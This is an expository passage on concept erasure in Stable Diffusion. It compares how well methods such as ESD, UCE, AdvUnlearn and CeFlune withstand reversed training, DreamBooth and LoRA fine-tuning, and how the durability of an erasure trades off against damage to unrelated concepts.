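*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method that moves a model much further from its original weights by repeatedly mixing its current weights with random ones. If random numbers made up 10% of each new mixture, the original weights would keep about 35% of their strength after 10 rounds and 1% after 44. With enough rounds, the model would resemble an untrained network, which is slow to learn anything. It would also have lost everything it was meant to retain, so a usable version has to stop early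 or keep training on that material.

### Training ESD and UCE checkpoints backwards

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Ping Liu and Chi Zhang erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried to restore them with two kinds of training. The first, which ran for about 200 steps, reversed the ESD objective. ESD subtracts the effect of the concept's name from the model's noise prediction, while the reversed version adds that effect to the prediction for a more general prompt, such as "a photo of a building" for churches. The second was DreamBooth, a common personalisation method that ties a few pictures of a subject to a rare word.

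The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

| Checkpoint | Original | Erased | After reversed training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, church | 77.0 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| ESD, average of ten objects | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE, church | 77.0 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| UCE, average of ten objects | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Reversed training undid ESD completely, but the concept may not have come from the erased checkpoint. Liu and Zhang's formula doesn't specify whether the original or the erased model supplies the target predictions. The results fit the original better, because an ESD checkpoint has learned to steer away from churches when given the word "church", and strengthening that effect should not bring them back. If the original did supply the predictions, the training copied the concept from it, much as subtracting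 Δ does, and the 76.7% is weak evidence about what the erased checkpoint still contained.

DreamBooth has a similar problem, because training on its pictures can teach the model the object as well as uncover it. After DreamBooth training, the UCE checkpoint for chain saws produced recognisable chain saws in 98.5% of images, compared with 77.3% for the original model. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which were still recognisable in 68.5% of images, but DreamBooth lowered that to 15.0%.

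By the final figures, ESD was easier to undo with reversed training and UCE with DreamBooth, but UCE started from a weaker erasure. DreamBooth added about 47 points to both methods, while reversed training added 76 points to ESD and 38 to UCE. Each checkpoint is a fixed distance from the original, so distance alone cannot explain why the gains differed widely in one test and not in the other. The route that the later training takes must matter too. Reversed training probably retraces ESD's path more easily than it can undo a UCE edit, which came from a formula. Liu and Zhang suggest instead that UCE held up better under reversed training because it changes the concept so little, which is the opposite of what one would expect if small edits were the easiest to reverse.

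Painters' styles also came back. ESD lowered the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and descriptions of five styles from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed training raised it to 0.217. For Van Gogh alone, the similarity fell from 0.189 to 0.055 and then rose to 0.191. The DreamBooth results for styles are harder to trust because they include a similarity of 0.971 for Caravaggio. The original model scored 0.226, and pictures that match their prompts well usually score around 0.3.

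Liu and Zhang also state the proposition that if a small change to the weights gives the model any chance of drawing the concept for some prompt, the erasure did not truly remove it. This is more a definition than a result. It does not specify how small the change must be, and a diffusion model gives almost any picture at least a tiny probability.

According to the abstract of a revised version, which covers six erasure methods, the weights stay within a bounded distance of the original after erasure is reversed. This would suggest that reversal leads back towards the original instead of to a new solution only if the bound is tight, because any finite training run ends within some distance of the original.

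### A small LoRA on frozen checkpoints

Later training can also add new weights and leave the erased ones unchanged. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Manyi Li and colleagues tested this on their own method, CeFlune, and five others. CeFlune trains only the layers whose activity over the course of generation differs between a prompt that names the concept and an empty prompt. Its training objective is based on ESD's.

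For each method, Manyi Li and colleagues took a checkpoint with Van Gogh's style erased, froze it, and trained a new rank-4 LoRA for 100 steps on pictures in his style. The erasure rate in the table is the share of images for which Van Gogh was not among a classifier's ten most likely artists. The second column shows how much of the model each method involves when it erases parachutes instead of his style.

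| Method | Share of weights involved (parachutes) | Van Gogh erasure rate before the LoRA | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.66% | 92% | 72.5% |
| CeFlune | 1.05% | 99% | 0% |
| ConceptPrune | 0.09% | 74.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| SPM | 0.16% | 53.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| UCE | 1.8% | 43.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| ESD | 76.5% | 90% | 1.5–18.5% |

A low-rank addition was enough to bring the style back in five of the six checkpoints. The share of weights each method changed doesn't explain the exception. ESD changed about three-quarters of the model and lost nearly all of its erasure, while AdvUnlearn changed less than one per cent and kept most of it. But this share doesn't measure how far the weights moved, since a method can change most of them very slightly or a few of them a great deal. Manyi Li and colleagues did not report that distance.

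The length of a UCE edit Δ should make little difference to whether a LoRA can undo it. With a single target, Δ = uvᵀ, and a LoRA can cancel it exactly by setting BA = −uvᵀ. This uses one of the LoRA's four available directions, whatever the length of u. A longer edit may take more training steps to cancel, but the cancellation is no harder for the LoRA to represent.

The ConceptPrune result shows that a concept can return without the weights going back. ConceptPrune sets selected weights to zero in the feed-forward layers, and the new LoRA changed only the attention layers. The deleted weights therefore stayed at zero while Van Gogh's style returned. Because the two changes affect different weights, their lengths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

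‖Δ + N‖² = ‖Δ‖² + ‖N‖²

Here N is the change that the LoRA makes. If the erasure had length 3 and the LoRA change had length 4 and was perpendicular to it, the restored model would lie 5 from the original, further away than the erased checkpoint. A model can therefore move further from the original while recovering the erased concept.

The test has no control for ordinary learning, so some of the Van Gogh style's return may have come from the training pictures, which the original model generated in its own version of the style. Training the same LoRA on a style the original model had never learned would show how much of the effect can come from 100 steps of training alone. Siddiqui and colleagues used their retrained classifier for such a comparison.

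### Why AdvUnlearn held out

AdvUnlearn trains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back. Its durability could come from this adversarial training or from the location of the edit, which appears to be the text encoder. To erase parachutes, AdvUnlearn changed six linear layers with 7.09 million parameters in total. That matches one layer of Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, which has four 768 by 768 attention matrices and two 768 by 3,072 feed-forward matrices. Liu and Zhang also group AdvUnlearn with methods that work on the text encoder.

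If the Van Gogh edit was also in the text encoder, the LoRA never received the normal text vector for his name. The edited encoder might turn "Van Gogh" into a vector close to the one for an ordinary painting. The LoRA would then have to tie his style to a vector that also stands for other paintings, which is probably harder than repairing a damaged link between his name and his style.

In that case, the U-Net in the AdvUnlearn checkpoint is the original and can still paint in Van Gogh's style as well as before. The durability would come from the text encoder's position in front of the U-Net. Running the same LoRA test on a non-adversarial text-encoder edit would separate the two explanations. Longer training would also help, since the erasure had already fallen by almost 20 points in 100 steps and might fall further.

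How well a method resisted adversarial inputs did not predict how well it resisted training. Manyi Li and colleagues ran five automated attacks that searched for prompts, reference pictures or starting noise that would bring back six erased concepts. Averaged over the attacks and concepts, the success rate was 23.7% against CeFlune, 30.1% against AdvUnlearn, 52.7% against ESD and 61.4% against UCE. CeFlune resisted these attacks best, but the LoRA removed its erasure entirely.

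### Size and direction

Distance is also an incomplete measure. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Yuhao Sun and colleagues found that a small rotation of the cross-attention weights changed pictures of a cat more than halving the weights did. Rotating each column of a weight matrix separately, instead of rotating all the columns together, badly damaged the pictures.

The length of these changes follows from geometry. If a rotation turns every column by an angle φ, then

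‖QW − W‖ / ‖W‖ = 2 sin(φ/2)

where Q is the rotation. A turn of 5° is a relative change of about 9%, and it takes a turn of 29° to equal the 50% change from halving. Rotating the columns together or separately by the same angle gives the same distance, but only separate rotation changes the angles between them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the direction of the columns carries the meaning of a concept, and that the angles between them sustain the model's general ability. Their evidence covers only one concept.

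Sun and colleagues use this observation to erase concepts by rotation. Their method, OCE, looks for the orthogonal matrix P (a rotation or reflection) that minimises

‖PWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖²

As in UCE, C₁ holds the target vectors, C* their anchors and C₀ the retained concepts. The method stacks the vectors before and after the desired move into two matrices, multiplies one by the transpose of the other, and computes the singular value decomposition of the product, UΣVᵀ. The solution is P = UVᵀ.

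The two-dimensional church example shows how far such an edit can move the weights without destroying information. With W as the identity and nothing retained, OCE's basic formula sends the church vector (1, 0) to the anchor (0, 1). Because P preserves angles, the anchor has to move to either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The relative change is 141%, but the edited matrix still keeps "church" and the anchor fully apart, and multiplying by Pᵀ restores the original exactly. UCE with λ = 0 changes the weights less, by 100%, but it sends both vectors to (0, 1), so no later matrix can separate them from that output alone. OCE's full method also protects a large set of ordinary captions, which should keep the anchor from moving so far.

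A model's weights can move a long way without changing its pictures. In a cross-attention layer, the match between a word and an image position depends on the product of a query and a key. Multiplying every key weight by 10 and dividing every query weight by 10 leaves that product unchanged, so the model draws the same pictures even though the key matrix has a relative change of 900%. Later training would behave differently, though, because a step of a given size in the key weights would change the match a tenth as much as before, and one in the query weights would change it ten times as much. A model's resistance to fine-tuning can therefore change while its pictures stay the same, and tests that only generate images would not detect this.

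Nearby models can also differ in what they have forgotten. Cheng and Amiri's measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100 along one of the smooth paths they traced between unlearned language models.

### What durable erasure costs other concepts

Task vectors come closest to a controlled test of distance in an image generator. Raising the strength α makes the edit longer without changing its direction, so any difference in the result comes from distance. Searches for prompts that restore the erased concept failed at high α, which supports distance as a defence against unusual prompts, though the larger edits also degraded other concepts. Pham and colleagues did not retrain the weights, so whether distance also protects against fine-tuning remains untested.

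The same trade-off appears across the methods Lu and colleagues tested by searching for erased concepts. In the table, STEREO is a fine-tuning method built to resist such searches, and RECE is a closed-form method like UCE.

| Method | Erased concept recognised after the search | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
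| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |

The three methods that resisted the search best also damaged unrelated concepts most. Some of their resistance may come from this damage, since a model that draws worse in general also draws the erased concept worse. Even these methods did not always remove the concept, and Lu and colleagues point out that a model that looks robust to one kind of test can fail another. When they had the models fill in masked pictures, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 61.7% of the results after gradient ascent, not far below the 69.1% after UCE.

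Erasing a concept usually damages similar concepts more than unrelated ones. Manyi Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, then asked for images in the styles of five other artists, such as Monet and Picasso, and of five everyday objects, such as a cup or a dog. The table gives the percentage of images in which the requested content was missing.

| Method | Van Gogh | Five other artists | Five objects |
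|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| UCE | 43.5 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| CeFlune | 100 | 22.8 | 3.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0 | 27.2 | 0.7 |
| ESD | 90.0 | 37.0 | 0.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | 39.2 | 0.9 |

AdvUnlearn, the only method whose erasure survived the LoRA test, harmed other artists' styles less than ESD or ConceptPrune did, so among these methods more durable erasure did not mean more harm. UCE did the least harm, but it also erased the least.

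How much CeFlune damaged the model varied with the concept. Its checkpoint for parachutes scored 19.6 on a CLIP test with ordinary captions, compared with 25.8 for the original model, but its checkpoint for churches scored slightly higher than the original. AdvUnlearn's scores on the same test fell by less than half a point for Van Gogh and for each of the four objects. Its erasure was durable but took much more computing time. Erasing parachutes took 53 hours with AdvUnlearn, about three and a half hours with ESD and 1.4 seconds with UCE.
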